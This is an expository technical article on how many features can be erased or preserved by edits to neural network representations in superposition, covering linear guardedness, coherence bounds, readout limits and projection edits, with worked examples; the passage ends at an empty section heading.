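# How many features can be erased or preserved at once when representations are in superposition

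## Features as overlapping directions, and what it means to erase or keep one

A neural network layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", whose strength the network represents. People often want to remove a feature, such as gender from the text representations a classifier uses, or hazardous biology from a language model. Superposition makes this harder because features that share a space cannot all change independently. How many features one edit can remove, and how many others it can leave intact, depends on the features' geometry and, more than one might expect, on what counts as removed or intact.

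### Activations, features and directions

For every input, a network layer produces a vector of d numbers, its activation. Embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, typically have d in the thousands. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set out the usual assumption about how features relate to this vector. Feature i assigns a number zᵢ to each text, and it has a representation vector aᵢ, the direction it adds to the activation when it is active. The activation h is the sum over all n features:

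h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

A cheerful text about a cat is thus represented by adding a "cat" vector to a "happy" vector, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Reading feature i back takes a second vector, the probe vector bᵢ, whose inner product with h should be zᵢ. The inner product equals zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ plus an interference term zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ for every other active feature j. To keep "happy" from interfering with the cat reading, the cat probe has to be at right angles to the happy representation vector, though the two representation vectors can overlap.

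Interference stays tolerable because few features are active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which activates features for tennis, each player, a championship match, England and a decisive victory, and leaves a vast number of others at zero. The sparsity, k, is the largest number of features active on any one input. The dictionary is the full list of representation vectors, and its coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different vectors in it. Once n exceeds d, the vectors cannot all be at right angles, so μ is above zero.

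*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the superposition account in its current form. Earlier interpretability papers had speculated about the idea, but Elhage and colleagues gave, as far as they knew, the first unambiguous demonstration. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU at the output (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). Given five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were nearly always active kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Overlap causes little error when features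 are sparse, because they are seldom active at the same time, and when only one is active, the ReLU removes any negative interference. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks.

In a real network, nobody knows the dictionary in advance. It is commonly estimated with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. It might rewrite the Wimbledon headline as a tennis vector plus a handful of others. The estimate is imperfect. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, and about 70% of the features in the 4,000-feature autoencoders had a match in every larger one. That is more stable than the method's reputation suggests, but an edit aimed at one of the remaining 30% may target a vector the network does not use as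 a unit. Some layers may not need such a tool. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that individual neurons in some layers of language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

### What counts as erased

A reader is any function that predicts a feature from the activation. The most common guarantee covers only linear readers, which take a weighted sum of the activation's d numbers and add a constant. *LEACE* (2023) defines an activation as linearly guarded against a feature if no linear reader beats a constant guess, under any convex measure of error. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for inputs with the feature and inputs without it. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex error measure, a linear reader's average error on each group of inputs is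 at least its error at that group's average activation. If both groups share the same average, the reader does no better than giving every input the same answer.

Equal averages are easy to check and produce, but they don't rule out every way of detecting a feature. Suppose an activation is zero without the feature and +1 or −1, equally often, with it. Both averages are zero, but the square of the activation is 0 without the feature and 1 with it. In X-ray embeddings, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found that a chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after its presence had been linearly erased. An erased concept can also leak when one reader uses another's output. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that the predictions of a classifier with several classes can reveal the concept, even when the classifier belongs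 to the simple family the erasure was meant to stop.

Under a stricter standard, no reader of any kind can recover the concept from the edited activation. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, express this as statistical independence, meaning that the edited activation has the same distribution whatever the value of the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses the equivalent condition of zero mutual information and derives an upper limit on how much other information can remain. Some of that other information would be lost even if the directions didn't overlap. If nearly every text that mentions a dog also mentions a leash, an activation that preserves "leash" carries information about "dog", even when the two vectors are at right angles. Simai and colleagues therefore have to assume that the concept is independent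 of all the information they want to keep.

Much work on language models uses a weaker standard, requiring only that the model's behaviour no longer show the feature. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained to forget a set of news stories. When asked for the year of a party mentioned in one of them, it answered 2004. The right answer was 2005, which a small decoder trained on the model's layer 28 produced. They explain that a model picks its next word by comparing scores, so information stored along a direction that raises every score by the same amount can remain in the activation without affecting the output. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests for this kind of hidden information in image classifiers by restoring the original strengths of the relevant sparse autoencoder features in the edited model. If the model then recognises the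 forgotten class again, the edit had only suppressed it.

Independence implies linear guardedness. A silent output implies neither, so a count of erased features based on outputs will tend to flatter the edit.

### What counts as preserved

In the most literal sense, keeping a feature means leaving the activation vector unchanged. *LEACE* aims for this by choosing, among all linear edits (with a constant allowed) that achieve linear guardedness, the one that makes the smallest average squared change to the activation. But a small average change may still fall entirely on one feature that matters. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) raises roughly this objection and adds the condition that the edit leave the covariance between the activation and a chosen task label unchanged.

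That condition suggests a more useful definition of keeping a feature, which is that later layers still read it correctly. Those layers apply fixed weights, so a feature is kept if its old probe still returns the old value. Suppose again that the cat and happy features have overlapping representation vectors and probes that separate them perfectly. Subtracting from every activation its component along the cat vector changes the happy vector, because part of it lay along that direction. The happy reading stays the same because the happy probe is at right angles to the cat vector. With more features than dimensions, no set of probes can separate every pair this cleanly, so the protection is only partial.

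"Preserved" can also mean that behaviour outside the erase set stays the same. This is the easiest sense to measure and the least informative, since a test score can stay the same when a feature that the test doesn't involve disappears. Behaviour can also stay the same when a feature's value can no longer be recovered accurately, but this is more benign. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that a later layer may use a feature without recovering its value to any particular accuracy.

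Which of two erasure methods is better can depend on whether erasing a feature means removing it from the output or from the activation. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built networks that store 16 features in four dimensions, with features A and B in opposite directions. When they removed B's direction, the score for detecting B in the output fell from 0.853 to 0.499, where 0.5 is chance, and the error on A more than doubled. Retraining only the output weights to suppress B gave almost the same detection score, 0.504, with no added error on A. Retraining is clearly better judged by outputs, but it left B in the activation, and restoring a single number, the constant added to B's output, brought the detection score back to 0.820.

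### Three kinds of edit

A projection edit is a fixed linear map that removes the erased directions from every activation, whether or not the unwanted feature is present. It therefore also removes the parts of other features that lie along those directions.

A conditional edit first estimates which features are active, then subtracts only the unwanted ones among them. The estimate usually comes from a sparse autoencoder. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) describes an early version by Farrell and colleagues (2024), who ruled out autoencoder features that were often active on text they wanted to retain, picked those most often active on the text to forget, and set each one to a fixed negative value whenever it became active. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) uses a graded variant that suppresses 50 to 500 features,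 each in proportion to how much more strongly it responds to the text to forget, and leaves all other autoencoder features unchanged.

A weight edit changes the network's parameters instead of intervening on its activations at run time. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains that an update that shifts the representation of one person or thing also shifts every other representation aligned with it. A common precaution is to confine the change to the null space, the directions in which a weight matrix can change without altering its output on the retain set.

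### Three colours in a plane

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. Three features, red, green and blue, share a plane, so n = 3 and d = 2. Their representation vectors have length one and stand at 120 degrees to each other:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of the three vectors have a cosine of −1/2, so μ = 1/2. The vectors sum to zero, so full white lands on the same point as black, and a dark red lands on the same point as a salmon pink. If at most two colours are ever active (k = 2), every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one combination of colour intensities. Shi and colleagues note that when only one colour is active, the readings along the other two vectors are negative, so a ReLU removes them and recovers the colour exactly.

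Projecting out red here means setting the first coordinate to zero, so green becomes (0, √3/2) and blue becomes (0, −√3/2). Each loses a quarter of its squared length, in line with the formula in Samanta and colleagues, by which a vector with cosine ρ to the removed direction retains a fraction 1 − ρ² of its squared length. The two vectors now point in opposite directions, so an activation with green at strength g and blue at strength b becomes (0, (√3/2)(g − b)), which preserves only the difference between the strengths. Before the edit, green and blue at full strength made cyan, at the point (−1, 0), which is identifiable with k = 2. Because that point lies on red's axis, erasing red also erases cyan, even though the input contains no red.

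The number of features this edit preserves depends on what counts as preserved. If the vectors have to be unchanged, it preserves none. If only one colour is ever active, it preserves both green and blue, provided that the reader multiplies its result by 4/3 to make up for the lost length. If green and blue can be active together, it preserves neither, because full cyan and black have become the same point. A slanted projection does slightly better by the strictest criterion, because it can send red to zero and leave green unchanged. But the three vectors sum to zero, so blue must then become the exact negative of green.

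Projecting out two colours removes everything in the plane. Red and green, for example, span the plane, so a linear map that sends both to zero also sends blue to zero.

The other kinds of edit work differently. Red and green at full strength together give the point (1/2, √3/2). If k = 2, a conditional edit can work out from this point that red and green are both at full strength, then subtract the red vector and leave green's vector untouched. If all three colours are equally active, the activation is zero, so the edit cannot work out which colours are present. A weight edit could delete the weights that read red. Red would then never appear in the output, and green and blue would be unaffected, but a new readout could still recover red from the activation.

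### The question

The erase set contains s features, and the vectors of the retain set span r dimensions. An edit must work on every activation in which at most k of the n features are active, each with a strength between 0 and 1. It succeeds if no reader in the chosen class can recover any erased feature beyond a tolerance ε, and the reading of every retained feature stays within ε of its true strength. The question is how large the erase and retain sets can be, given d, n, k and ε.

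## How many features fit in a space of given size

An edit can preserve only what a reader could recover beforehand, so the capacity of the unedited layer limits every edit. That capacity depends on how many features are active together, on the kind of reader, and on whether the reader must succeed on every combination of active features or only on most. For example, a space of 2,304 dimensions can hold a billion directions with no two having a cosine above 0.2, but a simple guarantee that features in that space are readable covers only three active at once.

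### The smallest possible overlap

When n vectors share d dimensions and n exceeds d, their coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, cannot fall below the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

Shi and colleagues derive this bound from the n × n table of inner products between n vectors in d dimensions, each scaled to length one. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of the eigenvalues are nonzero because the vectors lie in d dimensions, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. The squared entries of the table have the same sum, so subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the n(n − 1) other entries. Their average square is therefore at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest square is at least as large as the average.

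For the three colours in a plane, the bound is 1/2. For a layer with d = 2304 and n = 65,536, it is about 0.0205, just under 1/√d, which is 0.0208. Doubling the number of features to 131,072 raises it only to 0.0206. Once features greatly outnumber dimensions, the bound depends almost entirely on d.

A dictionary of unit vectors has the smallest possible average squared overlap when it is a tight frame. A tight frame covers all directions evenly, so the squared inner products of any unit vector with the dictionary add up to n/d. To reach the Welch bound, the dictionary must be an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair also overlaps by the same amount. The three colours form an equiangular tight frame. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' small networks learned is a tight frame but not an equiangular one. Its neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81, so its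 coherence is 0.81, above the bound of 0.61.

Equiangular tight frames exist only for certain values of n and d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues draw on a classical result that 1/μ in such a frame must be an odd whole number unless n is d + 1 or 2d. For d = 2304 and n = 65,536, 1/μ would have to be 48.9, so no such frame exists, and the lowest achievable coherence is somewhat above 0.0205.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that a network cannot get around the bound by using probe vectors that differ from the representation vectors. The same lower limit applies to the average squared interference under any linear probes, provided that each probe returns 1 for its own feature at full strength. Without this condition, interference could always be reduced by scaling down the probes, which weakens the signal equally. In the colour example, shrinking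 the probes until red reads as 1/10 and the other two as 1/20 cuts the largest interference from 1/2 to 1/20, but the ratio of interference to signal does not change.

A result in Shi and colleagues' survey illustrates the same tradeoff. If all features vary equally and independently, the best linear probes for a tight frame have a total squared error n/d times smaller than that of probes equal to the representation vectors. For d = 2304 and n = 65,536, that is a 28-fold improvement. But the best probes are the representation vectors multiplied by d/n, so a feature at full strength would read as 0.035. These probes reduce total squared error by shrinking their outputs nearly to zero, which would make them useless to a later layer that depends on the feature's actual strength.

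A low average overlap doesn't guarantee that features are distinguishable. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a dictionary made of several copies of the same set of d perpendicular vectors. This dictionary is a tight frame and has the minimum average squared overlap. Yet every feature shares its direction with at least one other, so no reader can tell them apart, and any edit that erases one erases the others.

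### Why random directions do almost as well

Randomly chosen vectors can have low coherence. Suppose a coin flip sets each coordinate of each vector to +1/√d or −1/√d. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, and its size is typically about 1/√d. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this size exceeds μ by 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair overlaps by more than μ is at most n²·exp(−dμ²/2). Garg and colleagues start from this calculation to prove their positive result. For a fixed μ, the exponential factor shrinks fast enough as d grows that n can grow exponentially with d.

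With d = 2304, the formula gives a less than 1% chance that any pair among a billion random vectors overlaps by more than 0.2. But at a tolerance of 0.1, it covers only about a hundred vectors with 90% confidence, far fewer than the 2,304 that could all be perpendicular. "Exponentially many" describes growth as d increases, so it may not guarantee a large number at a particular d.

For 65,536 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the formula gives a probability above 97% that the coherence is below 0.15. That threshold is about seven times the Welch bound. A typical pair overlaps by only about 0.02, but the few pairs that happen to overlap most determine the coherence of a random dictionary.

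### From small overlaps to readable features

When several features are active, their interference adds up, so they may be hard to read accurately even if each pair overlaps only slightly. Garg and colleagues ask how large the dimension d must be to read every feature to within ε of its true strength, on every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. Their answer depends on whether the readout is linear.

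If the reader can be non-linear, d of order k log(n/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements. One reader that works is basis pursuit, which selects the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed activation. With a suitable dictionary, such as a typical random one, that list is exactly the true one.

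When k of n features are active at once and each feature has one fixed linear probe, d dimensions are enough if d is of order k² log n, and d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). For fixed k, d grows only with the logarithm of n for both linear probes and non-linear readers, so a layer can store a number of features exponential in d. Linear probes allow fewer features to be active at once, because doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions that suffice for a non-linear reader but roughly quadruples the number that linear probes require.

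The proof that k² log n dimensions are enough uses a random dictionary, with the representation vectors as probes. Each feature's reading equals its true strength plus at most k interference terms, each no larger than μ, so the error is at most kμ. Choosing μ = ε/k keeps the error within ε, and the calculation for random vectors then gives d of order k² log n/ε².

The constants in this guarantee are large. If features are either fully on or fully off, an error below 0.5 is small enough to tell the two apart. Even then, with d = 2304, n = 65,536 and a coherence of 0.15, the guarantee covers only three active features. A dictionary at the Welch bound, if one existed, would raise that to only 24. Guaranteeing readings to within 0.25 with ten active features would take about 86,000 dimensions, which is more than the 65,536 needed to make all the features perpendicular.

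The lower limit shows that no choice of dictionary or probes can avoid the k², apart from logarithmic factors, so its proof has to cover every dictionary and every set of probes. Here, feature j interferes with feature i if i's probe responds to j's representation vector by more than ε/k in absolute value. If 2k features interfere with feature i, at least k of them push its reading in the same direction. When those k are active together, the reading is wrong by more than ε. The proof therefore only needs to show that, when d is too small, some feature has 2k others interfering with it.

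The responses of every probe to every representation vector form an n × n table with diagonal entries close to 1 and rank at most d. Alon (2003) proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and entries smaller than η everywhere else has rank at least on the order of log n/(η² log(1/η)). With η = ε/k, a table whose rank is below this bound must contain at least one interfering pair. One pair is not enough for a contradiction, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of r = n/(4k + 1) features. If d is below order (k²/log k) log(n/k), every such group contains an interfering pair.

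The proof now uses a graph with one dot per feature and a line between any two features that interfere. Every group of r dots contains at least one line, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least n²/(2r) − n/2 lines. Each line corresponds to a large entry in the table, so some row must contain at least n/(2r) − 1/2 large entries. For the chosen r, that number equals 2k, which completes the proof.

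Garg and colleagues also prove a version for features that are either on or off, where the readout only has to distinguish the two states. Adding a constant and an activation function such as ReLU helps by at most a constant factor. An increasing function never reverses the order of the scores, so a readout that separates "on" from "off" after applying the function could also do so with a threshold on the original scores.

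These are worst-case results, and average-case results can be quite different. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent features stored in opposite directions of a single dimension, each on with probability p. The best linear reader explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU reader explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. It fails only when both features are on and cancel to zero. That one combination hardly affects the average, but it is enough for the reader to fail Garg and colleagues' criterion with k = 2.

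### Representation vectors can overlap almost completely

As with the cat and happy features, representation vectors can overlap without causing interference. Garg and colleagues take this to an extreme with a simple construction. They start from nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₙ and two further vectors, a* and b*, that are nearly perpendicular to the rest and to each other. Feature i then gets

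representation vector aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*, and probe vector bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*

With λ = 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probe vectors. A feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of about 0.1. Linear reading still works because a* and b* contribute almost nothing to the inner product of bᵢ and aⱼ, which is therefore roughly that of cᵢ and cⱼ.

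A measured coherence of 0.9 would therefore not prove that the features are hard to read, or that removing one must disturb the readings of the others. The construction is also relevant to sparse autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder often assign different directions to the same feature. Researchers have disagreed about which direction is the true one. In Garg and colleagues' framework, decoder weights correspond to representation vectors and encoder weights to probe vectors, and the two need not match.

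The arrangement has a price. In the proof, the original vectors must overlap 16 times less than before when λ = 3, which multiplies the sufficient number of dimensions by 256. The vectors are also about three times as long. Garg and colleagues show that limiting length brings back the familiar geometry. If no vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's representation and probe vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². The cosine between two different representation vectors is at most

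εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴)

As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, each feature's two vectors converge and different features become perpendicular, but only slowly. With γ = 1 and a reading error of 0.1, the formula still allows a cosine of about 0.55 between different features.

### Every combination of active features, or most of them

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a reader that only has to identify which features are active, where each feature is either on or off. The reader takes the inner product of the activation with each representation vector, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. A feature counts as detected if the result is positive. A conditional edit requires much the same detection step before it subtracts anything.

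One example is an equiangular tight frame with 50 features in 25 dimensions, in which every pair overlaps by 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are on, a feature that is off reads at most 3/7 and one that is on reads at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between those values always separates them. If four are on, a feature that is off can read as high as 4/7 and one that is on can read as low as 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no threshold can always separate them.

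The same arithmetic gives a limit of about √d/2 active features for any equiangular tight frame in which n is much larger than d. This limit assumes that some feature has enough positive and enough negative overlaps to cause both bad cases. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove this by showing that, whenever n exceeds d + 1, the signs are fairly balanced for all but at most one feature. In frames with exactly d + 1 vectors, such as the three colours, the overlaps can all be negative. Interference then never makes an absent feature look present, and the reader works with d active features.

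Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that random dictionaries can handle at least about √(d/log n) active features and at most order √d. The true limit seems closer to the first figure. Li, Jiang and colleagues (*The Ball and the Box*, 2026) studied the related task of detecting whether both features in a pair are on. They found that when n is very large compared with k, a random dictionary needs d of order k² log n to succeed on every combination. The extra logarithm is consistent with the √d result for equiangular tight frames because such a frame holds at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors. When k is near √d, log n is therefore at most about four times log k, and the logarithms in Garg and colleagues' lower limit cancel up to a constant.

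More active features can usually be identified at once if they are a random set. In the 25-dimensional example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues plot a case with six features on, twice the number guaranteed, and a threshold of 6/7 still identifies all six. Their general result assumes that each feature is on independently with probability k/n. For a tight frame with low enough coherence, the reader identifies exactly the right features with high probability when k is up to order d/log n.

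The two results differ because interference adds up differently. In the worst case, every active feature overlaps with the same probe in the same direction. Each contributes about 1/√d, so the total is about k/√d, which becomes comparable to the signal when k reaches order √d. In a random set, some contributions are positive and others negative, and the constant added by the reader cancels their average. The remaining interference has a variance of at most about k/d, so its typical size is at most about √(k/d), which is small when k is well below d. The factor of log n appears because the reader must recover all n features correctly at once, and a few of those n readings will have unusually large interference.

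Li and colleagues calculated the threshold for random sets precisely, for a dictionary with normally distributed coordinates. To leading order, the number of dimensions needed is

k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n − k)))²

For d = 2304 and n = 65,536, this allows about 40 active features, compared with the three that the coherence argument guarantees in every combination. The formula is exact only in the limit of large k and n, so 40 is a rough figure. Li and colleagues also cite a result by Donoho and Tanner (2009) that basis pursuit recovers typical sparse lists of non-negative numbers from about 2k log(n/k) dimensions. For the same d and n, that would allow about 200 active features. When n is large enough that log k is negligible next to log n, both requirements approach 2k log n, so a non-linear reader's advantage shrinks on random sets but remains in the worst case.

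Recovering a feature's strength is harder than detecting whether it is active. In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' theorem for random sets, requiring every output to be within δ of the correct value reduces the permitted number of active features by a factor of at least 1/δ², so accuracy to within 0.1 permits at most a hundredth as many. Even detection requires a minimum strength, because, as Borobia and colleagues point out, an active feature becomes indistinguishable from an inactive one in any dictionary as its strength approaches zero.

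Real inputs probably fall between the worst case and the random one, because related features, such as those in the Wimbledon headline, are often active together. If their vectors also overlap, their interference will tend to add up instead of cancelling, by an amount that depends on the overlaps in trained models. An edit that has to work on every activation with k active features is guaranteed to work only within the worst-case limits, but an edit that may fail on rare combinations can work with far more features.

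### Computing with features takes more room than storing them

A later layer usually does more than read features one at a time. For example, it might detect that a text both mentions a dog and is a question. Li and colleagues compared the two tasks using the same random dictionary and random sets of active features. When n = k⁴, reading individual features takes about 18k log k dimensions, and detecting every pair takes about 50k log k. The threshold for pairs has to be below the sum of the two lowest active readings and above the sum of the highest active reading and the highest inactive one, so several extreme readings can combine to cause an error. Detecting pairs takes at most four times as many dimensions as reading single features, and the ratio approaches 1 as n becomes very large relative to k.

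The gap between how many features a network can store and how many it can compute is much larger when the network must be able to perform any task in a large family. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit (2024) considered networks that compute N chosen pairs of features and output the results in any specified order. Specifying an order takes about N log N bits, which the weights must store. A network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices, each weight stored to a fixed precision, holds on the order of d² bits. N can therefore be at most on the order of d²/log d, whereas a layer of width d can store a number of features exponential in d.

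This limit does not apply to every individual task. Shi and colleagues also describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) in which a single layer makes all pairs of n features readable using about √n neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. These pairs give roughly n²/2 outputs, many more than d²/log d. This does not contradict the limit, because the network performs one fixed task and does not need weights that could encode any ordering. However, the logarithmic factors may be very large. In a version where each input has its own neuron, the width is proportional to the eighth power of log n, and that power is about 25 billion for a million features.

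Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random layers make the combination of every pair of features readable without any training. Finding a combined feature with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. A retain set containing everything a probe can detect would include many combinations that no later layer reads, and protecting them would leave less room for an edit.

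## What a fixed linear edit can and cannot do

A fixed linear edit applies the same matrix P to every activation. Erasing s independent features removes s of the d dimensions, and the edit can leave other features exactly unchanged only if together they span at most d − s dimensions. If small changes are acceptable, the edit can preserve far more features. In an evenly spread dictionary, the other features lose only about s/d of their squared length on average. The five limits below are original elementary calculations, except for a few credited results. Published erasure methods, which work from covariances instead of a known dictionary, are covered afterward.

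### Exact erasure and exact retention

Suppose a fixed linear edit P must leave every retained representation vector unchanged. If those vectors span the whole space, every activation is a weighted sum of them, so P leaves every activation unchanged and erases nothing.

In a layer with d = 2304 and n = 65,536, any 2,304 linearly independent features (3.5% of the dictionary) span the space. A linear edit that preserves them exactly cannot erase any other feature. In the colour example, green and blue span the plane, so no linear map can leave both unchanged and remove red.

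When the retained vectors don't span the space, what matters is whether their span meets the span of the erased vectors. A vector v that lies in both would have to satisfy Pv = 0 and Pv = v, which is possible only if v is zero. Conversely, if the two spans share nothing but zero, a basis of one and a basis of the other are linearly independent of each other. A linear map can take any values on independent vectors, so some P sends the first set to zero and fixes the second. With s independent erased vectors and a retained set of rank r, this requires

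s + r ≤ d

Here r counts dimensions, so 10,000 retained features confined to a 500-dimensional subspace would use up only 500.

Even when this condition is met, the edit can magnify other features or noise. Let u and e be unit vectors in the retained and erased spans, chosen so that the angle θ between them is as small as possible. The vector u − (cos θ)e has length sin θ, but the edit sends it to u, which has length 1. Every P that meets both requirements therefore stretches some vector by a factor of at least 1/sin θ. If a third feature or noise points along u − (cos θ)e, the edit magnifies it by 1/sin θ. For red and green, which are 60 degrees apart when sign is ignored, this factor is 1.15. At 10 degrees, it is almost 6.

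The smallest angle between two randomly oriented spans in a large space is close to 90° − arcsin√(s/d) − arcsin√(r/d), a standard result in random matrix theory. With d = 2304 and 100 erased features, protecting 1,000 dimensions leaves an angle of about 37 degrees and a factor of 1.7. Protecting 2,000 dimensions leaves 9 degrees and a factor of 6, and protecting 2,100 raises the factor to about 11. Exact protection is still possible in all three cases because s + r ≤ d, but the factor becomes large well before s + r reaches that limit.

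### Sharing the loss among all survivors

An orthogonal projection gives no feature special protection. It removes from every activation the part that lies in the erased span, and the cost is easy to add up when the dictionary is a tight frame. The erased span has s perpendicular unit directions, each with squared inner products that add up to n/d over the dictionary, so the n features together lose sn/d of squared length. The erased features account for s of that, since each loses its full length of 1. The survivors lose the other (n/d − 1)s, which is an average of

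(n/d − 1)s / (n − s)

each. With d = 2304 and n = 65,536, the average survivor loses about 4% when s = 100 and about 43% when s = 1,000. When n is much larger than both d and s, the formula is close to s/d.

In a tight frame, orthogonal projection changes the surviving features' vectors by the smallest total squared amount of any linear edit that erases the same features. If P is such an edit, the change it makes is M = P − I, and the total squared change over the dictionary is n/d times the sum of M's squared entries. That sum is at least s, because M turns s perpendicular directions into their negatives, and orthogonal projection reaches this minimum. An edit that leaves one surviving feature unchanged must therefore change the other survivors by at least as much in total as orthogonal projection changes all of them. In the colour example, orthogonally projecting out red produces a squared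 change of 1/4 each in green and blue, a total of 1/2. The slanted projection that erases red and leaves green unchanged sends blue to the negative of green, a squared change of 1.

If each probe equals its feature's representation vector, a feature at full strength reads as 1 minus its loss, even with nothing else active. For readings to stay within ε of the truth on average, s can be at most about εd. With ε = 0.1, that is about 240 features out of 65,536. Scaling the whole activation back up would restore the readings but, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out, would magnify the interference equally.

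If the erased features span fewer dimensions than there are features, the loss to the remaining features depends on the number of dimensions. Erasing 1,000 features that span only 100 dimensions would cause an average loss of 3% instead of 43%. A family of closely related features may therefore be removable with little loss to the others, although any feature inside the same span that was meant to be kept is erased too.

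The other exception arises when probes differ from representation vectors, because lost length is a good guide to damage only where the two roughly coincide. In a construction by Garg and colleagues, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, so projecting out one of them removes about 81% of every other feature's squared length. The readings still barely change, because the edit subtracts about 0.9 times the erased vector from each remaining feature's vector, and that feature's probe has an inner product near zero with the erased vector.

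### The survivor with the worst overlap

An average loss of 4% could hide a few features that lose nearly everything. Coherence gives a limit for each survivor separately. A survivor's inner products with the s erased vectors are at most μ each, so their squares add up to at most sμ². If the erased vectors were perpendicular, that sum would be the loss. Since they overlap, the sum has to be divided by the smallest eigenvalue of their s × s table of inner products. The table has ones on its diagonal, and the other entries in each row add up to at most (s − 1)μ in absolute value, so no eigenvalue is below 1 − (s − 1)μ. This gives

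loss ≤ sμ² / (1 − (s − 1)μ)

provided the denominator is positive. The colours show that the formula cannot be improved in general. With μ = 1/2, it allows a loss of 1/4 when one colour is erased and of 1 when two are, and both match what happens.

For the larger layer, suppose the dictionary were a tight frame whose coherence was at the Welch bound of about 0.0205:

| Features erased | Average loss per survivor | Largest loss the formula allows |
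|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 4.2% | no limit below 100% |
| 1,000 | 43% | no limit below 100% |

The guarantee holds only up to about s = 1/μ features, where μ is the dictionary's coherence. That limit is about √d, or 48 features, for a dictionary with coherence near 1/√d, but at most six for a random dictionary with a coherence of 0.15.

This breakdown says little about typical losses, because the formula assumes that every overlap is as large as the coherence and that all the overlaps add to the loss. In a random dictionary with normally distributed coordinates, a survivor's loss stays close to s/d. With 100 features erased, the typical loss is about 4%, and the worst among the 65,000 or so survivors is likely to be about 7%. A guarantee based on coherence therefore ends when the number of erased features reaches the square root of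 d, but the edit itself fails there only for specially arranged features, like the three colours.

### Fewer dimensions for the survivors to share

Keeping most of its length doesn't make a feature readable, because interference from other survivors also changes. After the edit, n − s survivors share d − s dimensions. Garg and colleagues' lower limit for linear probes applies to any set of vectors, so it applies to these, even if someone refits every probe after the edit. Reading all survivors to a fixed accuracy, with up to k active, requires

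d − s ≥ C (k²/log k) log((n − s)/k)

for some constant C that depends on the accuracy. Rearranging gives a ceiling on s, but the theorem leaves C unspecified, and the ceiling is very sensitive to it. With k = 10, d = 2304 and n = 65,536, C = 1 would allow more than 1,900 erasures and C = 6 only about 14. So the result shows how the ceiling moves with k and d without giving a number for any real layer. The companion result, that k² log n dimensions are enough, doesn't carry over. It lets the designer pick a dictionary, whereas an edit has to work with whatever vectors are left.

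If a random dictionary has normally distributed coordinates and the erased features are chosen without regard to the rest, the remaining features form another random dictionary in d − s dimensions. Li and colleagues' leading-order formula then estimates how many features can be active, in a typical combination, while a linear readout still identifies them all. Erasing 100 features leaves the estimate at about 40, and erasing 1,000 lowers it to about 25. This decline is smaller than a 43% loss of squared length might suggest, partly because the remaining features' signals and the interference between them shrink together.

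### Erasing a concept without knowing the dictionary

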